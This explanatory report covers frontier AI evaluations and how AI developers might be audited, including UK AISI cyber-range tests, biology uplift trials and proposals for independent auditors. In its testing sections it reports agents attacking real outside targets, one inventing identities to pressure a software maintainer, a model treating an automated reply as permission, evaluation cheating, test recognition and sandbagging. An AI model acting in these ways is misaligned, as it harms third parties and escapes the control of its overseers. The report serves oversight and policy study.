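UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. In April 2026 it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

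These networks had no defenders, and the tests did not penalise agents for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access.

The institute then spent five months on a harder network, "Zero Energy", which imitates a company doing sensitive research. The designers did not plant a route for the agent to find. The agent gets no login details and must recover a scrambled copy of an administrator's password from the research section. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, did this in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and cost $168 per run.

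| Model | Simulated network | Finished attacks | True success rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
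| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

A regulator would still have to decide which result should trigger action. OpenAI calls the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework "Critical", and says safeguards at this level must stop attackers from using the model to exploit unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or carry out whole attacks on hardened targets. OpenAI had already concluded that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold, and UK AISI's researchers said their findings supported this for both Astra models, according to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026).

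Irregular, a private testing company, reached a more cautious result in September. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws, but that the company saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two results may differ because the testers meant different things by "hardened". Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security staff, and UK AISI had switched off one of Windows' defences because it did not work well inside the simulation. A configuration error also let the agents reach internal systems that they should have had to break into.

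Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. That seems reasonable even though the simulation had no defenders, because many real networks are less secure than the simulated one.

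### How much ten runs can show

If an agent succeeds in three of ten attempts, its observed success rate is 30%, but with so few attempts its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Statisticians call this range the 95% confidence interval. If the true rate were 7%, the agent would succeed three or more times in only about one in 40 such tests. If it were 65%, three or fewer successes would be equally rare. Rates outside the range would make such results even less likely. The last column of the table uses the same calculation.

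With intervals this wide, small differences between models mean little. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported two successes in ten for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, and UK AISI later reported three. Even Mythos Preview's rise from 3 to 6 could be luck. If both versions were equally good, a gap at least that large in either direction would appear more than a third of the time. The later version was probably better, because it also completed Cooling Tower, which the first version could not.

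Three successes in ten attempts are still enough to justify a warning. Even if the true success rate were only 7%, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, provided nobody noticed the failures and shut the attacker out.

### Exam questions and a laboratory trial in biology

For biological weapons, examiners usually start with specialist-written questions about handling pathogens, with agreed answers. They can put the questions to the model directly, or give them to novices and let only some of them use a model. It is worrying if novices with a model score about as well as experts.

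*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used the second method. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with language models averaged 27.7%, while those with only the internet averaged 5.1%. On a similar test about human pathogens, the scores were 41.3% and 10.4%. Across all the question sets, access to a model raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, and novices with a model often came close to the experts or beat them.

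In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether models also help novices in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models from mid-2025 or with the internet alone. The participants tried the main steps of reverse genetics, a method of producing a virus from its genetic material: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The researchers decided beforehand to count only participants who completed all three steps as successful.

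Four of the 77 people with a model succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without one (6.6%), so the trial found no benefit from the models. But with only nine successes, the confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates was wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might have more than doubled a novice's chance of success or cut it by about three quarters. The researchers would have needed roughly 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

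Access to a model may have helped with one step, growing cells. Among participants who stayed for the whole study, 80% of those with a model succeeded, compared with 63% of those without. This is weak evidence, because the people who dropped out may have differed between the groups and because the researchers also compared the groups on other tasks, which made it more likely that at least one difference would arise by chance. When they included everyone, the difference in growing cells fell just short of statistical significance.

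Some official claims have been more alarming. In December 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously beyond them. That may be true of other procedures, but the randomised trial is better evidence than a press release on whether mid-2025 models help novices produce a virus, and it rules out a very large benefit. It doesn't show what a novice could do with the models of December 2026, which are more than a year newer.

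An examiner can run the same question set on every new model within days. But a laboratory trial needs volunteers, equipment and supervision, so it makes sense to reserve trials for models that score well on the questions.

### Watching for actions nobody asked for

In July 2026 UK AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new simulated network with an existing one. It switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and let the agents use the open internet, mainly so that they could download tools. It told the agents to solve the network but gave no instruction either way about attacking anyone outside it.

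The exercise became a behaviour test by accident. On 28 July the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems and stopped the runs within an hour. Researchers then searched the records of all 122 runs, using software and their own reading, for actions outside the task. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions in 10 runs, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to put pressure on a volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. (Anthropic has also disclosed accidental breaches during its tests.)

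The overall failure rate was 8%, but rates differed widely between models. Mythos 5 failed in nine of the 43 runs in which UK AISI tested it (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol failed in one of 35. The other five models had no failures in 44 runs between them.

It is hard to say how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could solve the network only by going beyond the task. But other agents went beyond the task even though they had everything they needed. One agent also left public messages that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. The formula behind the table assumes that they were, so it would make the 21% look more precise than it is.

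UK AISI's next test also simulated the internet. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the institute checked whether the model would carry out a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker corrupts software that other people will later install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed the attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The first two percentages would fit 14 and 3 completed attacks in 48 runs each. If GPT-5.5 also had 48 runs, its true rate could still be about 6%.

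The researchers then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply probably wasn't written by a human. The two older models never asked for permission. An agent that accepts an automatic reply as permission is not under much control, though a developer might take its questions as a sign of caution.

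In its own tests, by contrast, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. In one of OpenAI's simulations, Astra received 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket.

Both findings can be right, because a model may behave better on most work and worse in a situation that resembles a known failure. An inspector needs both kinds of test. An average over ordinary tasks can hide a dangerous reaction to an unusual one, and a simulation built around an old incident doesn't show how often that situation comes up.

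### What a clean record would show

Suppose that all 122 runs in July had gone as intended. If an agent misbehaves in a proportion *p* of runs, the chance of seeing no failure in 122 independent runs is:

(1 − *p*)^122

This chance is 5% when *p* is about 2.4%. The examiner could therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 2.4%, but not that it was zero. Dividing three by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer.

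The limit applies to each model separately. If UK AISI divided the 44 clean runs equally among the five other models, each had about nine, and nine clean runs are consistent with a failure rate as high as 28%. An examiner would need 299 clean runs to show that the rate was below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it was below 0.1%. Even then, a company whose agents carried out a million tasks a day could have up to 1,000 failures daily.

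A single success can show that a model has a dangerous capability, as long as the model did not cheat. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so examiners have to read the records to learn whether an agent broke into the target or used a shortcut that would not exist in a real attack. They also have to report errors in their own set-up, such as the head start in Zero Energy.

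Showing that a danger is absent takes much more evidence than showing that it is present. The examiner must run the model many times, in conditions like those it will meet in use, and try hard enough to bring out whatever it can do. OpenAI amended the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, six days after publication to add that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

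### When a model recognises the test

More runs don't help if the model behaves differently whenever it notices it is being tested. In April 2026, UK AISI found that OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, could identify the institute by name from inside a closed test environment, even though researchers had taken some precautions to hide where it was. The agent also worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

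The nonprofit laboratory Transluce measured a related effect in August. Its researchers gave models the same tasks but changed who appeared to be asking. When that person appeared to work for an AI laboratory, the models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person, but newer ones no longer did. An inspector who looks for such remarks could therefore wrongly conclude that a newer model had not recognised who was asking.

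A model that recognises it is being tested may seem less dangerous than it is, but it may also seem more dangerous, because a model that thinks everything around it is fictional may attack a target that it would leave alone in real life. UK AISI named this as the main limitation of its supply-chain simulations. Its investigation of the July incident found mixed evidence about when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

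Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, wants examiners to sample a model's work when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that samples of past use don't help anticipate new problems. That is a good reason to keep the simulations, but samples would still help examiners check whether a model behaves the same way in simulations as it does in actual use.

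UK AISI has tried to make its simulations more convincing by using information from real incidents. It believes it can scale up this method substantially, but says that it also needs to spot failures that no earlier model has shown, and that how to do so is an open technical question.

### Ability that a test does not bring out

A capable model can do badly on a test if the examiner stops it too soon. UK AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task on its main set of short cyber tasks so that it can compare new models with old ones, but acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do. On the simulated networks, recent models were still improving when they reached the limit of 100 million tokens.

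A fixed limit on computation is useful for measuring a trend, but an inspector who wants to know whether a model is dangerous should allow as much computation as a serious attacker could afford. This need not be expensive, at $168 a run for GPT-6.2 Astra. Inspectors may also underestimate the danger by making the agent work alone. In the Zero Energy tests, UK AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, who might intervene when an agent got stuck.

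The model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI and its collaborators have tested ten ways to detect it. If the score stays low after fine-tuning, more computation and help from a specialist, the examiner has much better reason to believe the model lacks the skill.

### When the tests become too easy

Once every model gets nearly full marks on a test, inspectors can no longer use it to tell which model is more dangerous. UK AISI's set of short cyber tasks had reached this point by May 2026. Only six of the tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five and solved the sixth when given more tokens. Irregular's individual challenges in attacking networks and in finding and exploiting flaws had a similar problem in September, when GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on them.

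UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its cybersecurity test Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it, taking five hours on its fastest run. The institute said the test "was solved the first time we used it", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

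Designers have to build such tests for models that don't exist yet. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, it would double again during the five months it takes to build a network like Zero Energy.

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that UK AISI is preparing a harder version of the simulation, with stronger isolation between its parts. Agents will start either inside or outside the network, so researchers can measure breaking in separately from what happens afterwards. The institute also wants to add active defenders to its networks, so agents would have to avoid detection. GPT-6 Astra scored only 52% on that skill in Irregular's tests, almost the same as its predecessor.

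### Short deadlines and changing versions

Executive Order 14409 provides for at most 30 days of inspection before release, so inspectors cannot build a new test after the model arrives. Even an existing test can take days to run. A typical Zero Energy run with GPT-6 Astra took about 43 hours, so one machine could complete 16 runs in a month. Inspectors can run many copies at once, but people still have to check the records for cheating and unexpected behaviour.

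UK AISI has published a tool that runs each test only until the estimate is precise enough. It has also released software to help examiners follow an agent's work and find the parts to read closely. Neither tool would make a laboratory trial like Hong and colleagues' fit into a month, so an examiner with that deadline would have to rely on question sets for biology.

The developer may meanwhile change the model. Two versions of Mythos Preview had the same name, but one finished 3 of 10 attempts and the other finished 6. UK AISI warns that its estimates can change meaningfully with later versions of a model. An examiner who tests an early version should therefore repeat at least the most important tests on the version the developer plans to release.

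Changes to the safeguards matter too. OpenAI responded to the Zero Energy result by saying that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the public version had stricter protection against dangerous cyber requests, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. UK AISI had deliberately switched the safeguards off. OpenAI's protection would not stop someone who stole the model's weights. Haigh also expects open-weight models with comparable skills to appear during 2027.

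## Who would do the inspecting: agencies, private auditors or an industry body

Who employs and pays inspectors affects which tests exist and how frankly they report the results. UK AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy network for testing models, and British taxpayers paid for it. A private evaluator would have needed a donor or a client to pay for it, and the most likely clients are the companies whose models it would test.

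A government can employ the inspectors itself, or let private auditors do the work under public rules, as California and Illinois plan to do. It can also let developers fund a joint body that examines its own members. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed such a body, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerages. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor.

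| Arrangement | Who picks the examiner | Who pays | Who sets the standard | Who can remove the examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public agency | The government | Taxpayers | The legislature or the agency | The government |
| Private auditor, California's current laws | The company | The company | State law and the auditor's own methods | The company; the state can also strike the auditor off its register |
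| Private auditor, California's November proposals | Possibly the state | The company | The state | The state, by revoking a licence |
| Industry body modelled on FINRA | The body | Its members | The body, with a government agency's approval | The body |
| White House accord | The company | The company | The signatories | The company |

### Public agencies

CAISI tests models under agreements with their developers and has completed more than 40 evaluations. The think tank Third Way, which argues for compulsory vetting in *Check Before Launch*, says CAISI's $15 million budget is too small to assess models systematically. METR used about $400,000 of computing credits in its inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. At that price, the computing for about 37 inquiries would use almost all of CAISI's budget, before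 any spending on salaries.

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues put UK AISI's annual funding at £66 million and its technical staff at more than 100. They estimated that METR had 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research 15 to 20, and that only a few hundred people worked full-time for the organisations that assess the safety of frontier AI.

A developer can't dismiss a public agency, but it can stop sending models to an agency that has no legal right to demand them. CAISI and UK AISI have no such right, so their staff have some reason to stay on good terms with the companies, even though taxpayers pay their salaries. The EU AI Office is in a stronger position because it has a legal right to access models.

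### Private auditors in California and Illinois

GovAI researchers helped to write *Trust but Verify*, a report on California's SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The report describes the law as a first step and argues that California should strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI, since officials can't verify companies' claims without skilled people.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws to regulate independent AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

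Under AB 1405, anyone who sells or conducts certain AI audits in California must register with the state's Government Operations Agency by 1 January 2029. The rule applies to audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, or accept a job if a financial or other interest would probably impair their objectivity. They may not assign anyone who was materially responsible at the company for what they are auditing within the past 12 months. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove them from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

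SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier for auditors, the independent verification organisation (IVO). To qualify, an auditor must show the agency that it knows how to assess AI risks and choose suitable ways to measure them. An IVO then reports each year on its methods, governance and funding. If someone sues a developer over harm from a model, the fact that the developer was audited under this law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. It's unclear how much weight courts will give that fact, but the provision could lead developers to buy audits as legal protection, and a developer with that motive would have little reason to choose a strict auditor.

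The agency must also let companies reuse earlier audits done against similar requirements, after checking for gaps. This saves money, but the gaps could be large. For example, a company might have passed SOC 2, a common audit of how firms protect customer data, without anyone having tested its model for hacking skill.

Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September that brought some deadlines forward by about a year. The agency must now publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and open the register later that year at the latest.

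Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. An auditor who checked only a company's Illinois duties might not have to register in California, even if both were based in San Francisco, because California's registration rule concerns compliance with California law.

### California's November proposals

Newsom's order also asked for advice on stronger laws. The Government Operations Agency published its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists the four outside advisers as Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. In 2019, Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed licensed private regulators for AI.

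These proposals would make independent testing compulsory. The state would set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency, and licensed IVOs would turn them into test procedures. The IVOs would assess developers continuously and give state regulators unredacted findings, including the kind of material that OpenAI can currently keep out of evaluators' public reports.

The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or technical expertise. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the advisers also want California to consider having officials assign the evaluations. Companies would still pay the auditors' fees. They would also pay a surcharge, but because it would go to CalCompute, a public cloud-computing project, it wouldn't make auditors less dependent on the companies.

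In September officials were also considering whether outside organisations should write the developers' safety plans, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). An auditor who wrote a company's plan presumably could not audit it, because AB 1405 bars auditors from reviewing their own work. Each developer would then need two outside organisations, and the field has few of them.

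None of this is law yet. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a podcast episode in favour of the plan, Wiblin says that the legislature returns on 7 December and that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through.

### How an auditor checks a company's controls

Suppose a developer's safety framework requires a separate team to run hacking tests before every release. If the model scores above a certain level, the head of security must approve its safeguards in writing.

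The auditor first turns the framework into a list of checkable promises. A promise to get written approval from the head of security is easy to check, but a promise to apply "appropriate safeguards" is not, because the company can call almost anything appropriate. Brundage and colleagues found that companies' claims about their safeguards are often vague, which is partly why outsiders have mostly measured what models do and seldom confirmed specific claims.

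For each promise, the auditor works out which records should exist if staff kept it. Here these would include a dated test log, an identifier for the exact model version, and the signed approval. The auditor should start from a list of every model version the company put into use, including versions for its own staff, and look for a test of each one. An auditor who started from the test logs would miss any version that was never tested.

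A company may release too many updates for the auditor to check them all. Suppose it released 200 in a year and skipped the required test on 20 of them. If the auditor picks 25 updates at random, the chance of missing all 20 is only about 6%. If the company skipped the test on just two, the chance of missing both is 77%. Random sampling can therefore catch a company that is often careless, but it will probably miss a rare deliberate exception, so it makes sense to check every major release and sample only the minor ones.

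The auditor also needs to talk to staff, because the head of security can sign off on results without reading them. Recent guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, advise auditors to examine incentives inside the company, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). For example, an engineer whose bonus depends on the launch date may be slow to report a failed test.

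Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to compare the company's practices with regulations and industry best practice. The company should be able to correct factual errors before publication, but not to influence the conclusions. Under AB 1405, the final report must cover the audit's scope, results and limits, the remedies for any deficiencies, and whether the company followed its own safety standards. It must also include a signed statement of compliance.

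Readers of an audit need to know how much the auditor took on trust, so Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the second, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, the auditor sees more private information and examines the whole company. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet has the technical means to do this.

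### An industry body modelled on FINRA

FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation that gets most of its money from fees and fines on the brokerages it supervises. Under US law, nearly every firm that sells securities to the public must join. FINRA writes rules, examines its members and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, has to approve most of its rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions.

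An industry body for AI could probably pay engineers more than a government agency can, and it could update a technical rule without waiting for legislators. Taxpayers wouldn't have to fund it, and no developer could replace an examiner it disliked.

The AI industry, however, has far fewer companies. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it doesn't depend on any one of them for money, and it can expel one with little effect on investors. Only six companies signed the White House accord. If those six funded an AI body equally, each would provide about 17% of its budget, and expelling one could mean withdrawing a product that millions of people use. The founding members might also write rules that suit large companies and apply them to smaller competitors.

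FINRA's authority depends on compulsory membership and SEC supervision. If membership in an AI industry body were voluntary, a developer that received a bad report could leave.

Even with both safeguards, examiners can miss a lot. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering his fraud, which he ran through an investment advisory business outside their remit. The SEC had authority over that business but also missed the fraud, despite repeated warnings. Like FINRA, an AI body with a limited remit might miss problems outside it, such as a problem with a company's internal models if it could examine only public products.

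### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI signed the one-page accord. President Trump praised it as "tremendous self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

The companies promised four layers of checks. The first is internal controls that monitor models during training and use. The second is an internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes any problems, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains. The third is an independent external auditor, and the fourth is an independent committee of the company's board that reviews compliance.

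On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies to discuss how to carry this out. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement on the meeting, which gives these dates:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce how they will introduce technical controls |
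| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place, and "aim" to have the board committee meet |

The companies therefore have four weeks to hire auditors, who may start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. This needn't be a problem if the auditors help improve the standards. But an auditor who helps write a company's standards is partly checking their own work, which AB 1405 forbids in audits for California law.

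Four weeks is also a short time to find an organisation with the skill and independence to examine a frontier developer. Anthropic and OpenAI may turn to evaluators they already work with. Large accounting firms could supply many staff who can check records, but they would probably need help judging whether a test of a model was any good.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy on AI. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

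The Force has 120 days to report on the risks of AI, standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the possible effects of excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The deadline would be 1 February 2027, counting from the announcement. The Force's reported charter also proposes examining whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. These are the tasks of a policy committee, and the White House has not announced any power for the Force to inspect a company.

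Its leaders have hinted at what they might recommend. Kupor suggested in October that independent auditors could report to company boards, with officials still able to verify compliance and take enforcement action. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* quotes him as saying the government would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work". Clayton, who chaired the SEC during Trump's first term, has pointed to risk management at the SEC and the Federal Reserve as a model.

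Kupor's suggestion would add a public check to the accord, but officials would need a legal right to see the auditors' work. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has criticised the Force for lacking a durable strategy with authority from Congress.

### When the company chooses and pays

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator who wrote AB 1405, says evaluators have told her they need to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to maintain good relationships with AI companies.

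Pressure on an investigator can also come from depending on the company for computing power, access and analytical software, because the investigator has a lot to lose by offending it. For the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI gave METR $400,000 in free computing credits, which METR spent on a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. METR had good practical reasons to accept the credits, since it had many records to read in little time.

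Financial auditors have had similar problems. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Enron collapsed the following year after Andersen approved misleading accounts. Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, though companies still choose and pay their auditors. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can discipline them.

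Credit rating agencies were even less protected from client pressure. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank could show several agencies a bundle of mortgages, hear what rating each was likely to give, and pay only the most generous one. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits risk repeating this mistake. A developer could, for instance, ask several evaluators how they would test a model and hire the one with the easiest test.

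### Accreditation, pooled funding and assignment

Accreditation requires an auditor to satisfy someone besides the client. California's laws are a start, and Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", like the PCAOB, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Such oversight works best against obvious incompetence or dishonesty, since it's harder to prove that an evaluator slightly understated a worrying result.

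Strict accreditation reduces the number of auditors at a time when new laws are increasing demand, but lenient accreditation may allow firms to produce large numbers of cheap, superficial audits. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that quality standards can reduce this conflict but not remove it.

With pooled funding, developers pay into a common fund, and someone else uses it to pay the auditors. Siegel-Singh favours a pool with money from both companies and governments, and Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. If the accord's six signatories each contributed $20 million a year, the fund would receive $120 million annually, eight times CAISI's budget. Contributions would have to be compulsory, or companies could still threaten to withdraw their money.

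An auditor with a guaranteed fee may still worry about losing access to the company's next model. Having a third party assign the auditor deals with this more directly, because the company can't choose a friendlier one next year. In 2010, after the 2008 financial crisis, the US Senate voted for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to rate certain complex securities. The final law only required the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never set up the system.

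Some of the best evidence for these remedies comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Some factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and their factories reduced their emissions.

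The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which change mattered most. Pollution is also easier to check than AI safety, because anyone with the right instrument can repeat a chimney reading, while two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate. Brundage and colleagues consider the evidence on payment models too limited to recommend one.

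Random assignment also requires several capable auditors. If only one organisation is good at testing for deception, the state can either send it to every developer or accept weaker tests at some of them. Security rules that stop an evaluator from working at two rival companies would make this shortage worse.

More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators suggested another approach in a September letter. They want companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff, and to let the evaluators keep full editorial control. A group that left out a bad result would then risk another group publishing it. Siegel-Singh also wants evaluators to share their work so that others can judge its quality.

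### Arguments against a central regulator

Critics often object that a government agency would be too slow. Albergotti (2026) writes in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance* that AI oversight laws become outdated almost immediately, even when legislators pass them quickly. The compute thresholds in current laws support his point, but it applies more to writing rules than to testing. UK AISI, for example, has kept building new tests as models mastered the old ones. Legislators could set the aims in law and let the agency change its methods.

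Another objection is that the industry could capture the regulator, so that officials came to see problems as the companies do. Few people understand frontier AI, and they often move between companies, research groups and government. For example, by the time *Trust but Verify* appeared in November 2026, one of its writers had joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which helps carry out the state's AI law, another had joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI. *Trust but Verify* disclosed these moves, and nothing suggests that anyone acted improperly. But an official who may later want a job at a developer could hesitate to antagonise it. Private auditors recruit from the same small group, so they share this problem.

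The most serious danger is political misuse, which the Cato Institute also fears from vague federal powers. State officials have political interests too. CalMatters reports that Newsom, who is widely expected to run for president, criticized Trump's approach when he announced California's recommendations. If officials assigned auditors, a governor could send the harshest one to a company that had supported an opponent. Choosing auditors at random from a published list would leave much less room for this.

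### Arguments against private governance

Private auditors can work quickly and recruit specialists, but competition between them may lower standards if customers want an easy pass. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues for independent verification organisations (IVOs). Under this model, the government would set safety standards, competing licensed IVOs would test against them, and companies would opt in. Separating these roles is a real improvement on having one company build, test and set the standards, but the builder is still the tester's customer unless someone else assigns or pays the tester.

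Bauer-Kahan worries that companies may have models tested mainly to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that companies tend to do the minimum needed to comply with legal requirements, so assessors may find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes. Both can be right, because a compulsory audit gets inspectors into companies that would never have volunteered, but staff there may cooperate less than they would in a voluntary audit.

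Voters also can't remove a private auditor's managers if it approves a dangerous model, and they may have no right to see its files. The state could make auditors somewhat more accountable by requiring unredacted reports to regulators, as California's November proposals would.

### The proposals for federal law

OpenAI, Anthropic and Americans for Responsible Innovation all want outside checks on developers' claims, but have emphasised different problems. OpenAI's blueprint for federal law includes third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed the blueprint and found that the audits and other important requirements depend on earlier steps that OpenAI hadn't spelled out. For instance, an auditor can't fairly compare two developers' safety reports until someone has decided what the reports must contain.

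Anthropic's chief executive wants a law under which private evaluators would supply the evidence and public officials would decide whether to block a model. Anthropic has also endorsed pooled funding for evaluations. Under the two arrangements together, a developer would neither pay its evaluators directly nor rule on its own model. Anthropic would still contribute to the pool and has a commercial interest in the rules, so it would matter who controls the money.

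*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) warns that without a strong requirement for third-party verification, officials might enforce California's law only in fairly egregious cases. California has since created a framework for verifiers but still doesn't require developers to use them.

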